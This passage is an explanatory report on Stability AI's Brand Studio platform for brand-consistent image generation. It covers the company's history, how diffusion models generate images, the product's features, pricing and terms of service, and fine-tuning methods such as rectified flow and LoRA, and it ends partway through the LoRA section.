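# Stability AI's Brand Studio and brand-consistent image generation

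## Stability AI, Stable Diffusion and the need for consistent brand images

Brand Studio is a paid web platform on which marketing and advertising teams make and edit pictures with generative AI. Stability AI launched it on 8 April 2026, according to *Stability AI Launches Brand Studio Platform for Enterprise Creative Teams* (Hiller, 2026). Many programs can generate pictures, but Stability AI is selling pictures that look as if they came from one particular company. Its larger customers can train image models on their own brand to get them.

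Stability AI is best known for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description (the prompt). The company released it in August 2022 after working on it with the research group CompVis and the startup Runway. Stability AI (2026) put the downloads of Stable Diffusion models at more than 350 million. ABC News reported in *AI image-generator startup Stability AI looks for reshoot with new CEO* that the company struggled to capitalize on the technology while it dealt with lawsuits and misuse, and that its co-founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, quit in March 2024.

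On 25 June 2024 Stability AI (2024) announced new investors and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, who had run the film effects company Weta Digital. He was still chief executive in late September 2026, when *Stability AI CEO* (Cheng, 2026) reported his forecast that the company's tools would be essential to all music-making within a year. Brand Studio is thus one of several products. Stability AI's August 2026 funding announcement described its customers as professionals in music, gaming and entertainment and did not mention Brand Studio, although the advertising group WPP is both an investor and a partner.

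### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, named for the way it learns. Engineers collect a very large number of pictures with captions. A program adds random noise, like the static on an old television, to one of these pictures, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the picture remains. The model receives the noisy picture, its caption and a number for how noisy it is, and estimates the noise. The training program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model is good at telling noise from picture for almost any subject that a caption can describe.

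Making a new picture runs the same skill in the other direction:

1. The program fills a grid with pure random noise. There is no picture underneath.
2. A second network turns the user's prompt into a list of numbers that the model can work with.
3. The model estimates which part of the grid is noise, on the assumption that the prompt describes what lies beneath.
4. The program subtracts a portion of that estimate, which leaves a slightly cleaner grid.
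5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, typically some tens of times, until a clean picture stands where the noise was.

Stable Diffusion saves a lot of computation by doing all this on a compressed version of the picture, which it expands to full size at the end.

The prompt steers every round, and there is a common trick for making it steer harder. The program asks for two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

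estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

When w is 1, this is the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes, so the pictures match it more closely but usually vary less.

Two features of this procedure matter for brands. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time unless the user also fixes the noise. And the model works on the whole picture at once, so it does not store the product separately while it generates the background.

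### Weights, open-weight models and open source

The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold everything the model has learned, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the model as "a single file" of a few gigabytes, which needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card. The company put the weights online with the code and a model card, a document that sets out the model's limitations.

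Releasing a full image model to the public was unusual at the time. A week after the release, Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that one crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing". Anyone with a strong enough graphics card could download the model, run it at home and train it further on their own pictures. Stability AI had no practical way to take the model back once people had downloaded it.

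An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. To be open source in the strict sense, a model must also come with terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Stable Diffusion did not meet that standard even in 2022. Its licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed commercial use but set conditions on legal and ethical use, and anyone who shared the model had to pass on the licence too. Stability AI still sets conditions on use, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also binds people who run the weights on their own machines.

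People often use "open source" loosely, and many reports about Stability AI apply it to models that are only open-weight. Sean Parker, who became executive chairman in 2024, distinguished between open-source, open access and open-weight models in the company's announcement that June. The difference matters for any statement that Stability AI has "left open source", because its most famous model was never open source by the strict definition.

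### What a brand's pictures have to keep constant

A brand's visual identity is the set of features by which people recognise its pictures before they read a word. Companies write these down in brand guidelines. When Stability AI introduced a service for brand style, it listed the overall aesthetic, the colour palette and the lighting among the standards that generated media should meet. For advertising pictures, four elements do most of the work:

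- the palette, often down to exact colour values;
- the photographic style, which covers light, camera angle, composition and mood;
- the logo, a fixed drawing that nobody may redraw;
- the shape of the product itself, with its proportions, seams, labels and materials.

Some parts of a brand's images must be more exact than others. Photographic style is a matter of degree, and two people in the same marketing department might disagree about whether a picture has it. But a logo with one wrong letter is incorrect, and so is a product with an extra button. A shop that uses such a product picture is showing customers something it does not sell.

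An imaginary company makes one vacuum flask. The flask is squat and dark green, with a cork stopper, a copper band near the base and a small white fern as its logo. The marketing team wants pictures of it on a kitchen counter, beside a tent, on an office desk and in snow. They write one careful description of the flask and change only the words for the setting.

A general model might well return four attractive pictures of four different flasks. The flask might be taller beside the tent, as camping flasks tend to be, and have steel in place of cork on the desk. In the snow picture, its green might be bluer and its fern a different leaf. Drift here means that features that should stay fixed change from one picture to the next.

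The procedure above causes this. The model was not trained on pictures of this flask, so it has only the description to work from. "Dark green" covers a wide range of colours and "squat" a wide range of outlines. The model fills in whatever the description leaves open based on the flasks in its training data, and it does so anew for each picture, because each one starts from new noise and nothing carries over from the last. Reusing the same noise helps only partly. The new words for the setting change the estimate in every round, and since the model works on the whole picture together, "snow" affects the flask as well as the ground. A longer prompt narrows the range, but an ordinary sentence cannot specify an outline to the millimetre.

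Some change is legitimate. A real green flask looks bluer in snow light, and a photographer would leave it that way. So consistency cannot require identical pixels, and anyone who wants to measure it has to separate the effects of light and angle from real changes to the object, which is difficult.

Stability AI has used drift to sell its Brand Style service. The service's page repeats one scene, a person in a desert with one foot on a basketball, beside the statement that "Out-of-the-box AI isn't built for your brand." According to the captions, the ball is pink in some versions and orange in another, and the person wears shoes in one and no shoes in another. The pictures illustrate the problem, but they are weak evidence of how often drift happens or how bad it usually is, because Stability AI chose them and gives neither the prompts nor the name of the model.

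The two broad remedies for inconsistent brand images are to give the model reference images to follow alongside the prompt and to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of the brand's own pictures. Stability AI was selling fine-tuning before Brand Studio got its name.

### From Dream Studio to Brand Studio

Stability AI had a hosted product from the start. Its 2022 post releasing Stable Diffusion's weights directed readers who wanted more control and faster results to Dream Studio (then spelled as one word), a website where people could use the model without installing anything. Dream Studio was free in its first days. It later had a premium subscription with higher resolution and faster generation, according to WinBuzzer's *Stability AI debuts StableStudio, an open source version of the text-to-image solution* (2023). The idea for the product was slightly older than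 Stable Diffusion. Stability AI recalled that its developers first imagined Dream Studio as an animation studio for Disco Diffusion, an earlier image generator, and switched to still images in the summer of 2022.

For a while the company seemed ready to open up the website as well. It released an open-source version of the Dream Studio interface, called StableStudio, which SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases StableStudio to become an open-source platform for AI* (2023) dates to 17 May 2023. Stability AI argued that community development would serve users better than "a private iteration of a closed-source product". Dream Studio would continue as the company's own hosted copy. VentureBeat, in *Latest moves show Stability AI is fully committed to open source*, found the message somewhat muddled because Dream Studio itself was not open source.

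The customers changed after that. In 2023 Stability AI called Dream Studio a consumer application. On a later version of its home page, the company described it as "built for creative professionals" and said its outputs were safe for brands and ready for production.

In 2025 the company launched Stability AI Solutions, a set of services for large businesses. Each combined custom models with workflows, professional help and legal protection. Stability AI began with four, all for marketing, advertising and design: product photography, the design of new products, "digital twins" of mascots or fashion models, and Brand Style. Customers could run them on their own servers, connect them to existing software or use them through a website. WPP planned to offer them to its clients inside its own marketing platform.

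Brand Style is the closest predecessor of Brand Studio. According to Stability AI, the client provides its guidelines, creative direction and product details. Stability AI then trains private models on them and builds workflows around those models, and the client's team generates images on demand. *Brand Style by Stability AI*, the AWS marketplace listing, confirms that the team did this in Dream Studio. Dream Studio also had an edition for large companies. In *Dream Studio for Enterprise*, Stability AI offered to fine-tune private models on a brand's "visual identity, products, and any other IP" and called the software a "creative production platform", a phrase it also uses on the Brand Studio site.

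Stability AI's terms of service also replaced the name "Dream Studio" with "Brand Studio". ConductAtlas, a site that saves and compares copies of companies' terms, shows the old name in a copy from 19 March 2026 and the new one in a copy from 10 April (*Stability AI Terms of Service*, 2026). The change affected three sentences, found in the opening list of services and in the section on LoRAs, which are small add-ons that users train to adapt a model. The rights and duties stayed the same.

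A second ConductAtlas record dates the same renaming to 19 April, but it uses the same March copy for comparison as the first record, so it shows the same difference. When ConductAtlas compared the copies of 14 and 19 April directly, it found no differences in 214 sentences. Another record shows Brand Studio changing back to Dream Studio in March, but its "previous version" dates from April, so the comparison evidently ran backwards. The renaming therefore happened once, between 19 March and 10 April, a period that includes the launch on 8 April.

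One version of Stability AI's *Terms of Service* (2025) has an effective date of 31 July 2025 but uses the name Brand Studio throughout, more than eight months before the launch. Stability AI probably replaced the old name without changing the date. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), with the same effective date, still uses "Dream Studio". Stability AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 30 September, uses the new name.

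The launch of Brand Studio was partly a renaming, because Stability AI already sold the central offer, a private model trained on the customer's brand, as part of Dream Studio. It is harder to judge how much of the launch was renaming, since software can change a good deal while the contract keeps its wording. Stability AI also announced features under the new name, including one that plans and runs production in several steps.

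### Two claims about the launch

The first claim is that such a platform produces usable, on-brand pictures. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Brand Studio for brand-consistent image generation* describes it as a platform for creative teams that need visuals matching their brand identity. Stability AI goes further and promises that the custom models and saved campaign settings "ensure outputs follow brand guidelines". That is a strong promise, because the generation process begins with random noise. For the flask company, it would mean the right green, an intact fern and the same squat outline in all four settings, in pictures the team can publish without redrawing half of them by hand.

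The second claim is that Stability AI, once a major force in open-source AI, is shifting its focus to commercial products. The Decoder introduces the company this way, and Hiller likewise treats Brand Studio as a further step towards business revenue and away from pure open-source models. A paid product alone doesn't prove the claim, since the company offered a hosted service alongside its free weights from 2022 on. Akkaraju also promised when he took over in 2024 that the company would "continue to release the most cutting-edge open models". The claim holds only if the company has also changed which models it gives out, the terms on which it does so, or where it puts its money and effort.

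## What Stability AI's documents say Brand Studio does

Almost everything public about how Brand Studio works comes from Stability AI's product page, price list, help centre, how-to guides and terms of service. These documents are good evidence of what the company offers but much weaker evidence of how well the product works, because the company wrote them to sell or support it. Press coverage of the launch adds little, since reporters mostly condensed the announcement.

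For a monthly fee, anyone can use Brand Studio as a picture editor with a choice of image models. Only large customers get automated planning and training on a brand.

### Three levels of customisation

Shortly before the launch, Gnibus, who works in product marketing at Stability AI, explained the thinking behind the product in *BYOB (Bring Your Own Brand)*. Gnibus illustrated the argument with Stable Snacks, Stability AI's fictional crisp maker.

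The simplest level is prompting. Gnibus considers it good enough for exploring ideas and one-off pictures. But when a team needs precision, the prompt grows to the length of "an epic poem", and someone still has to run the result through several other tools to get one usable picture.

The next level is a custom model, which Stability AI makes by adding the brand's data "on top of an existing model". According to Gnibus, 20 to 100 pictures are often enough if they are varied, accurate and representative of what the model should learn. The team then tries successive versions, and people who know the brand decide by eye which is right. Stable Snacks got its photographic style this way, but the bag of crisps was missing from the picture. Gnibus concedes that no single model can handle the style, the correct product, the regional setting and the fine detail at once.

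Brand Studio therefore has a third level, the workflow, which chains models and tools together for a recurring job. The Stable Snacks workflow combines a tool that expands the user's short prompt, a custom model for the scene, a lighting adjustment, a tool that adds the bag of crisps and another that sharpens the detail.

So Stability AI does not claim that training a model on a brand is enough. For the imaginary flask company, a custom model might supply the right light and mood while a separate tool adds the flask, and an error in either tool's output would make the picture less accurate.

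### Brand Central, Brand ID models and Campaigns

Brand Central is where a team keeps these customisations. Stability AI's help-centre article *Brand Studio Subscription Plans Overview* describes it as a hub for guidelines, logos and custom settings that affect every picture the team generates.

Brand Studio holds the Brand ID models, Stability AI's name for image models trained on one brand. Stability AI says in the FAQ below its price list that such a model can learn anything from a photographic style to a specific product. 4o4-ai, a website that summarised the launch announcement, also lists the colour palette, design motifs, logo placement and composition. A model could learn that a fern logo belongs near the base of a flask and still draw the fern wrongly.

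Customers can train a Brand ID model with a self-service tool or have Stability AI's Applied Research team do it, and the two routes may not give equal results. Gnibus argued in *The brands leading AI adoption don't just prompt for on-brand creative* that giving a model a few images is not enough and that it often takes many versions to reach the final model. Most customers would also need several models, such as one for the overall style, one for the product and one for the font. That guide was about Brand Style, for which Stability AI's staff did the work. An entry in Stability AI's *Guides* also disparages "train your own model" platforms that promise instant brand perfection. The company now sells a tool for training one's own model but has not explained how much of the repeated testing the tool does for the customer.

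A Campaign is a saved set of guidelines for a region, audience or season that the user can select when writing a prompt. A team can make one by putting reference images in a folder, apparently without any training, or Stability AI's staff can build one to order from a combination of models and tools. Because these methods are quite different, we can infer little about how a picture was made from a company's statement that it used a Campaign.

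Large customers can also commission other workflows. The announcement's example, as 4o4-ai reported it, was an online shop's try-on workflow, which puts particular products on different people using the same steps for each picture.

### Curated Model Routing

Brand Studio does not depend on one image model. Its pool includes Stable Diffusion, Google's Nano Banana and Seedream from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Stability AI may change the selection. Curated Model Routing is the feature that chooses among them. According to Stability AI's *Six ways to create smarter, not harder in Brand Studio*, staff evaluate each model on four criteria:

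- brand consistency and style alignment;
- product accuracy;
- text rendering;
- audience relevance, which means whether the content and style suit the people the picture is for.

Users who already have a favourite can turn routing off in the advanced settings and choose a model by hand.

Hiller said that the system sends each request to whichever model scores highest for that use. If so, the scores apply to models, not to individual pictures. Staff might decide in advance that one model is best at lettering, and the router would then have to recognise requests that involve lettering. Hiller's description doesn't include checking the finished picture, so routing could improve results on average and still let through errors such as a flask with the wrong stopper.

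Stability AI's public documents also do not explain how routing works with a Brand ID model. Google and ByteDance have not released the weights of Nano Banana and Seedream, so a Brand ID model is presumably a version of Stable Diffusion or some other open-weight model. If the router sent a request to Nano Banana, the picture would reflect the prompt and any reference images but not the Brand ID model's training. Stability AI may well prevent this by turning routing off whenever a user picks a Brand ID model.

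To save money, Stability AI suggests trying out ideas with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the fastest and cheapest model in the pool, which returns four images in under ten seconds. The user then runs the refined prompt on a "higher-fidelity model". This is a sensible way to settle on a scene, but it does not carry the product's appearance over from the test images, because only the prompt passes to the second model.

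### Producer Mode

Producer Mode is for jobs that take several steps. The user describes what they need, and the software draws up a plan using the tools and the material in Brand Central, then carries it out once the user approves. The user can check the result of each step and regenerate a single step without starting again. This account comes from 4o4-ai's summary of the announcement. The Decoder wrote that Producer Mode makes plans and runs them automatically, without mentioning the user's approval.

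Working in stages makes errors easier to find and fix. If the scene is good but the product is wrong, the user can repeat the product step. But later steps build on earlier ones, so changing the scene would presumably mean redoing the steps after it. How the software handles this is not public.

Stability AI's *How to put together your first workflow in Brand Studio* shows what such a plan might contain, although here a person does every step. The user cuts a man out of a picture and saves the cutout separately, then widens the original picture to a 21:9 banner and removes him from it, leaving an empty background. To put the man back where they want him, the user has to open both files in an outside program such as Photoshop or Figma, so at least in this example, Brand Studio does not replace the designer's usual software. The user then enlarges the result from 2K to 4K resolution.

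### Tools for changing part of a picture

In ordinary inpainting, the user paints a mask over the region to change and writes a prompt for what should appear there. Precision Inpainting adds a sketch as a guide. In the example from Stability AI's *How to change exactly what you meant to with precision editing*, the user masks a person's foot, draws a rough diving flipper at the desired angle and types "diving flippers". The sketch determines the shape and position, and the prompt the content and style. Precision Inpainting takes longer than ordinary inpainting because it needs more computation.

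Hiller reported that Stability AI calls its editing "pixel-perfect", but that can apply only outside the mask, because the model may alter anything inside it. Stability AI tells users to leave some room around the object when they draw the mask, since a new object changes the shadows and light around it. Someone who swaps the flask's stopper this way risks also changing the rim of the flask.

A quicker method uses no mask. The user drags a finished image into the prompt bar and asks for a change in plain words, with up to three reference images at a time. Stability AI recommends this for fast changes and Precision Inpainting for detailed ones. Without a mask, the user sees no boundary limiting the change to one area.

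Product Insertion puts a product into an existing scene and fits it to its surroundings. It may be the most important tool for a company like the flask maker, but Stability AI has explained it less fully than the others. The result depends mainly on whether the tool keeps the pixels of the product photograph or redraws the product. Keeping the pixels would preserve the fern but might make the light look wrong, while redrawing the flask would make the light more natural but could introduce errors.

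The same trade-off applies to a tool that replaces the background of a product photograph. *Maximizing Editing Features*, in Stability AI's help centre, describes a slider from 0 to 1 that controls the light on the subject. High values preserve the subject's original appearance, and low values let the light change more to match the new scene. The company recommends a low setting, 0.1 to 0.4, for realism, so a team that cares about an exact shade of green would have to check it in every picture.

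Outpainting extends a picture beyond its edges. It helps with models that offer only a few formats, and it can make room for text, for example by turning a square product shot into a wide banner with the product on the right and a headline on the left. Stability AI promises an extension with "no seams" in its workflow guide, but in its help centre it advises users to widen the canvas by only 25 to 50% at a time and to repair any visible seams with inpainting. The help centre's description is probably more accurate.

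Stability AI's documents also show which errors it considers normal. *Getting Started with Brand Studio* tells users to regenerate a picture at least three times before changing the prompt, so they can tell a random glitch from a systematic fault. *Example Workflow* lists eyes and text as common failure points and tells users to check them at full size after the final enlargement. A team should therefore plan to discard some pictures and have a person inspect the rest.

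### An autumn banner for Stable Socks

The sock brand comes from the guide to Brand Style that Gnibus wrote when the service still ran in Dream Studio. Stable Socks is another invented company, and it needs pictures for its autumn 2025 launch. Gnibus describes these steps:

1. Stable Socks brings its brand style to Stability AI, including the palette, font, mood, lighting and kind of setting.
2. Stability AI trains models for the brand, typically a separate one each for the style, the particular sock and the font, and refines them over many versions.
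3. Its researchers join the models and some finishing tools into a workflow that gives every picture the retro 1990s look of the campaign.
4. The workflow appears in the software as a preset named "Stable Socks Fall Launch". A designer selects it and describes a scene, such as someone wearing the socks in a vintage car.

Gnibus's example ends with pictures like this one, and it has no banner. The rest of the job is an inference from Stability AI's general guides to Brand Studio, where the preset would probably be a Campaign:

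5. The designer generates several versions, picks the best and repairs small faults with inpainting before enlarging anything.
6. The designer moves the person in the socks to the right of the frame and extends the square picture to 16:9. This makes it about 78% wider, so at 25 to 50% a time it takes two or three rounds.
7. The designer adds the headline on the left. Brand Studio can do this if the user drags the picture into the prompt bar and describes the text.
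8. The designer enlarges the picture to 4K and checks the socks, the face and the lettering at full size.

A layout program may be the better choice for the headline because it sets the words in the company's actual font, whereas an image model draws the letters and can get them wrong. The socks are harder to keep accurate because the model used for them has to get the pattern right at the start, and every later edit that affects the feet could change it.

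An Enterprise customer could presumably ask Producer Mode for the banner and approve a plan with steps like these. Gnibus, a marketer, says that set-up takes weeks and that a team can then make pictures in minutes. These estimates are for a service that Stability AI's own staff configured, and the guide includes no timed example.

### Plans, prices and credits

The prices below come from a September 2026 copy of Stability AI's price list. The numbers of credits and users come from an undated Stability AI help-centre page that lists the same prices.

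| Plan | Price | Credits | Users | Brand Central and Producer Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Free | 500, once | 1 | No |
| Creator | $19 a month | 2,000 a month | 1 | No |
| Core | $50 a month | 6,000 a month | 1 | No |
| Enterprise | By quotation | By agreement | Unlimited | Yes |

All plans include the editing tools. Core adds Curated Model Routing to what Creator offers. Enterprise also includes single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their company account, and control over who can open each project. Stability AI also offers self-hosting and access through an API (a connection for other software).

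The last column matters most for the claim about on-brand pictures because it shows that only Enterprise customers get Brand ID models and the Campaigns in Brand Central. Someone who pays $50 a month gets a general picture editor with a choice of models and can supply reference images, but cannot train a model on the brand. The free trial has the same limit, so a reviewer cannot use it to test Brand ID.

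Press reports differed on Brand Studio's pricing. The Decoder wrote that it came in "a free Core version" and a paid Enterprise plan, while Hiller wrote that the company had not disclosed its prices. According to 4o4-ai, Stability AI was offering Core "for free to start". By July 2026, the product page showed that Stability AI offered a free trial of Core's features and charged $50 a month for Core itself. The free version described in the press was this trial, which ends when the user has spent the 500 credits. The July page did not list the Creator plan, so Stability AI probably added it between July and September.

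Stability AI charges for each generation or edit in credits, and the number depends on the computing power needed. A credit costs slightly less than one cent on the Creator plan and about 0.83 cents on Core. Unused monthly credits do not roll over, but users can buy more without changing plan. Stability AI's public pages do not give the number of credits per image, so readers cannot work out how many images a plan allows each month. That number matters because one finished picture, such as the banner, can take several attempts, two or three extensions and an enlargement.

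Customers who cancel keep their credits until the end of the billing cycle. Stability AI's *Refund Policies* says the company generally does not refund Brand Studio subscriptions.

These offers may have changed since. In early November 2026, Stability AI listed two Brand Studio how-to guides on its website. A copy of its *Guides* from 3 December lists neither, and by then the company had also removed Brand Studio and pricing from its home page menu. These changes don't establish that the product has closed, because the company may be reorganising its website, and its September terms of service still cover Brand Studio.

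### Ownership, uploads and indemnity

Under those terms, Stability AI transfers to the customer "all of our right, title, and interest (if any)" in the pictures the customer generates. The "if any" means that Stability AI may have no rights to transfer, and the terms do not promise that a generated picture has copyright protection. Other customers may get similar pictures from similar prompts, and the transfer does not cover those.

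Customers must not pass a generated picture off as human work. They also must not knowingly remove a mark that identifies a picture as AI-generated, unless Stability AI or the law allows it. They must not use the pictures to train a model that competes with Stability AI's. This restriction could affect a large advertising group that builds its own image tools.

Customers keep ownership of the photographs and guidelines they upload, but grant Stability AI a licence to use them to run the service. The company may also use this material to improve its products, which includes training models unless the customer opts out. Brand Studio users opt out by turning off a setting called "Training: Improve the Model for Everyone", according to Stability AI's *Privacy Center FAQs*. A company with photographs of an unreleased product would want to turn this setting off before uploading anything.

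The opt-out does not stop Stability AI from sharing inputs with the suppliers of outside models. For example, when a user presses the button that expands a short prompt, Stability AI sends the text to OpenRouter, which passes it on to Mistral AI or DeepInfra. Mistral AI may keep the text for 30 days. None of the three companies may use it for training.

Under a separate clause, a customer who shares a LoRA add-on gives Stability AI and the add-on's users an irrevocable licence to use it. The clause also lets Stability AI remove any LoRA from its services at any time without notice. If Brand ID models are LoRAs, Stability AI could remove a model that a marketing department relies on every day, unless the customer has negotiated other terms.

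The contract also promises much less than the product page, which says that pictures will follow the brand's guidelines. In the terms, Stability AI warns that outputs may not be "as you intended" and makes the customer solely responsible for checking them. It gives no warranty of accuracy or fitness for a purpose, or that a picture is free of other people's rights. Its total liability is limited to $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. For a Core subscriber who has bought no extra credits, that is $300. Such clauses are common in software contracts, so they aren't evidence that the product works badly. But they mean that a customer on the standard terms can't treat the promise about guidelines as a guarantee.

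Indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. An advertiser would want one from Stability AI in case a photographer or a rival brand sues over a generated picture. Under the public terms, however, the customer must indemnify Stability AI against claims that arise from using the service, including claims over the pictures. Yet on a June 2026 copy of its home page, Stability AI listed "indemnification" among the things it offers businesses. Both can be true because a separate written agreement takes precedence over the public terms, so a large customer can presumably negotiate protection that a Core subscriber doesn't get.

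The home page doesn't specify what the indemnity covers, and Stability AI doesn't publish its Enterprise contracts, so it isn't publicly known whether pictures from Nano Banana or Seedream are protected. With routing on, the software may choose an outside company's model without being asked. A customer whose contract protects only pictures from Stability AI's own models would have to turn routing off and select one of those models by hand to stay protected.

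### What Stability AI has not published

The largest gap in the technical description is how Stability AI trains Brand ID models. Gnibus's phrase about adding data on top of an existing model suggests fine-tuning, but not which kind. In its terms dated July 2025, Stability AI applied the clause on LoRAs specifically to Brand Studio and mentioned two related techniques "or similar technologies". Brand ID models are therefore probably LoRAs or something close to them, though Stability AI hasn't confirmed this. It also hasn't named the base model or said what training a Brand ID model costs, and it is unclear whether customers who leave can take the trained weights with them.

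Stability AI also does not publish its routing scores. It names its four criteria but not the test pictures or the judges, and it does not explain how it weighs the criteria. The weighting matters because a model that is excellent at lettering but poor at products might work for a poster but not for a catalogue. Customers can turn routing off and compare the models themselves, but they would pay for each attempt in credits.

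These documents also contain no test of consistency. A useful test would generate pictures of several real products in many settings and count those with a wrong colour, logo or shape. Repeating it with a general model given only reference images would show how much the training adds. Stability AI instead offers selected pictures for brands it made up, without saying how many attempts each one took.

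## How an image model is trained on a brand's pictures

Stability AI has not disclosed which training method its Brand ID models use. In a guide to the earlier Brand Style service, Gnibus called the process "iterative fine-tuning", a term that could describe most fine-tuning methods. Some competitors disclose more. According to Bria's *Tailored Generation*, the company's automatic service uses LoRA, and customers who take its model weights can choose full fine-tuning instead.

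Researchers have described both methods in detail. A Brand ID model is probably trained with a version of one of them, so this research is the best available guide to what such a model can learn and where it is likely to fail. None of the researchers tested Brand Studio.

### Choosing and captioning the pictures

Either method needs pictures with captions. For custom models in Firefly, its image generator, Adobe asks for 10 to 30 pictures of at least 1,024 by 1,024 pixels (*Best practices for training custom models*, updated in September 2026). The pictures should share a style but vary in angle, background and composition.

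Variety matters because the training program has no other way to separate the product from its surroundings. If the flask company photographs its flask only on one oak table, the model may learn the flask and table as one thing. In its 2024 advice on training with a particular subject, Adobe warned that the model memorises any large item in the images and will reproduce it later. Adobe also recommended that the subject fill at least a quarter of each picture.

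Captions also help the model separate the subject from its surroundings. Adobe tells customers to describe the objects that are not the subject. A caption such as "flask on an oak table beside a red mug" gives the model separate words for the table and the mug, so it is less likely to associate them with the flask. A feature that should always appear belongs in the subject's name. In Adobe's example, a customer who only wants grey cats should name the concept "gray cat". This name, the Concept ID, goes into every caption and later into every prompt.

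Adobe warns that if every caption for a style model includes "The background is solid black", the model will depend on that phrase and prompts without it will give disappointing results. For a logo, Adobe suggested naming it in only two thirds of the captions, but did not explain why it chose that fraction.

Firefly generates the first captions, and the user corrects them. Training then takes 30 minutes to several hours, according to Adobe's *Create and train custom models*. Enterprise customers can also enter their brand colours as exact codes before training.

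*Training models is the new creative process*, by Stability AI's creative director, Rosenberg, is the company's fullest account of the work. It describes training a model for Stable Socks, the invented brand. The socks did not exist yet, so the team made more than 30 synthetic training pictures with AI tools and a good deal of Photoshop. The team needed seven versions of the model. In the first, the sock changed from one picture to the next, skin looked too smooth and the colours were too strong. The fourth still occasionally got the sock wrong. Then the real socks arrived with some design changes and yarn that did not quite match, so the team had to revise its training pictures.

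Between the fifth and sixth versions, the researchers improved the model by rewriting its training captions by hand and removing pictures that were harming consistency. One researcher said this made the sock "close to 100% accurate" and prevented "context bleeding", in which the surroundings become attached to the subject. Rosenberg gives no counts to support the figure. A filter outside the model also contributed to the final look by lowering the contrast and saturation of each finished picture and adding grain.

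### The noise-prediction loss

Fine-tuning repeats the exercise by which the model first learned, but with the brand's pictures: the program adds noise, the model estimates it, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, introduced the use of compressed pictures for this. The mixture of picture and noise is

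z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t ε

and the quantity that training tries to make small, called the loss, is

L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

The symbols mean the following:

- z_0 is the compressed picture, and ε is the noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- t is the noise level, and a_t and b_t set how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains at that level.
- c is the caption in numerical form.
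- θ stands for the model's weights, and ε_θ(z_t, t, c) is the model's estimate of the noise.
- ‖ ‖² means squaring the error at every position and adding up the results.
- E is the average over pictures, noise and noise levels.

Each update replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights increases the loss fastest, and the learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

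The same loss appears in *CC-Diff* (2024), on satellite images, and in *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), and it has no term for brands, logos or products. The model learns that this flask has a cork stopper only because that helps it estimate the noise in photographs of the flask. A general model might estimate the noise as if the stopper were steel and get it wrong in that part of the image. Each update reduces that error a little.

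### Rectified flow in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5

Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 use a variant called rectified flow. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, described it for Stability AI. The noise level t runs from 0, a clean picture, to 1, pure noise, and the mixture is

z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε

As t increases, the mixture moves from picture to noise in a straight line. Its rate of change, the velocity, is ε − z_0 at every point on the line. The model estimates this velocity instead of the noise, so the loss becomes

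L_RF(θ) = E[ ‖v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (ε − z_0)‖² ]

where v_θ is the model's estimate of the velocity and the other symbols are as before.

For example, if a number in the compressed picture is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If the model estimates −1.2, the program can recover the original number in one step: 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8. In practice the estimate is imperfect, especially near pure noise, so the program takes many small steps.

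The two losses are closely related. Rearranging the equations gives ε = z_t + (1 − t)(ε − z_0), so any estimate of the velocity also gives an estimate of the noise. On the same straight path, the velocity loss equals the noise loss divided by (1 − t)², so the velocity loss gives more weight to noisy mixtures. *ConceptAttention* (2025) writes the loss for Stable Diffusion 3 and for Flux, a rival open-weight model, in the noise form.

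Esser and colleagues also trained more often on medium noise levels, where the velocity is hardest to estimate. They compared 61 versions of the training method, and the best one used rectified flow with this change. Plain rectified flow ranked below an older noise-prediction method. A company that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 would normally keep the original training loss, and it can prepare its pictures and captions as before.

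### LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each brand needs its own copy of the whole model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, originally for language models, that needs less memory and storage.

Much of a neural network consists of layers that multiply an input x by a matrix of weights W, which gives the output h = Wx. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, and ΔW normally has as many numbers as W. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change needed for one task is much simpler than that. In mathematical terms it has a low rank, which means that it acts in only a few independent directions. If W has d rows and k columns, any change of rank r or less can be written as a product BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. The layer then computes

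h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

where α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Training adjusts A and B and leaves W alone.

A matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has 4,194,304 weights. With a rank of 16, A and B each have 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 numbers, so the program trains 65,536 numbers, or about 1.6% of the original count. A reduces the 2,048 input numbers to 16, and B turns those 16 into corrections for all 2,048 outputs. Training on the brand's pictures can change this layer's output only through those 16 numbers, but a large model has many such layers, and each can have its own A and B.

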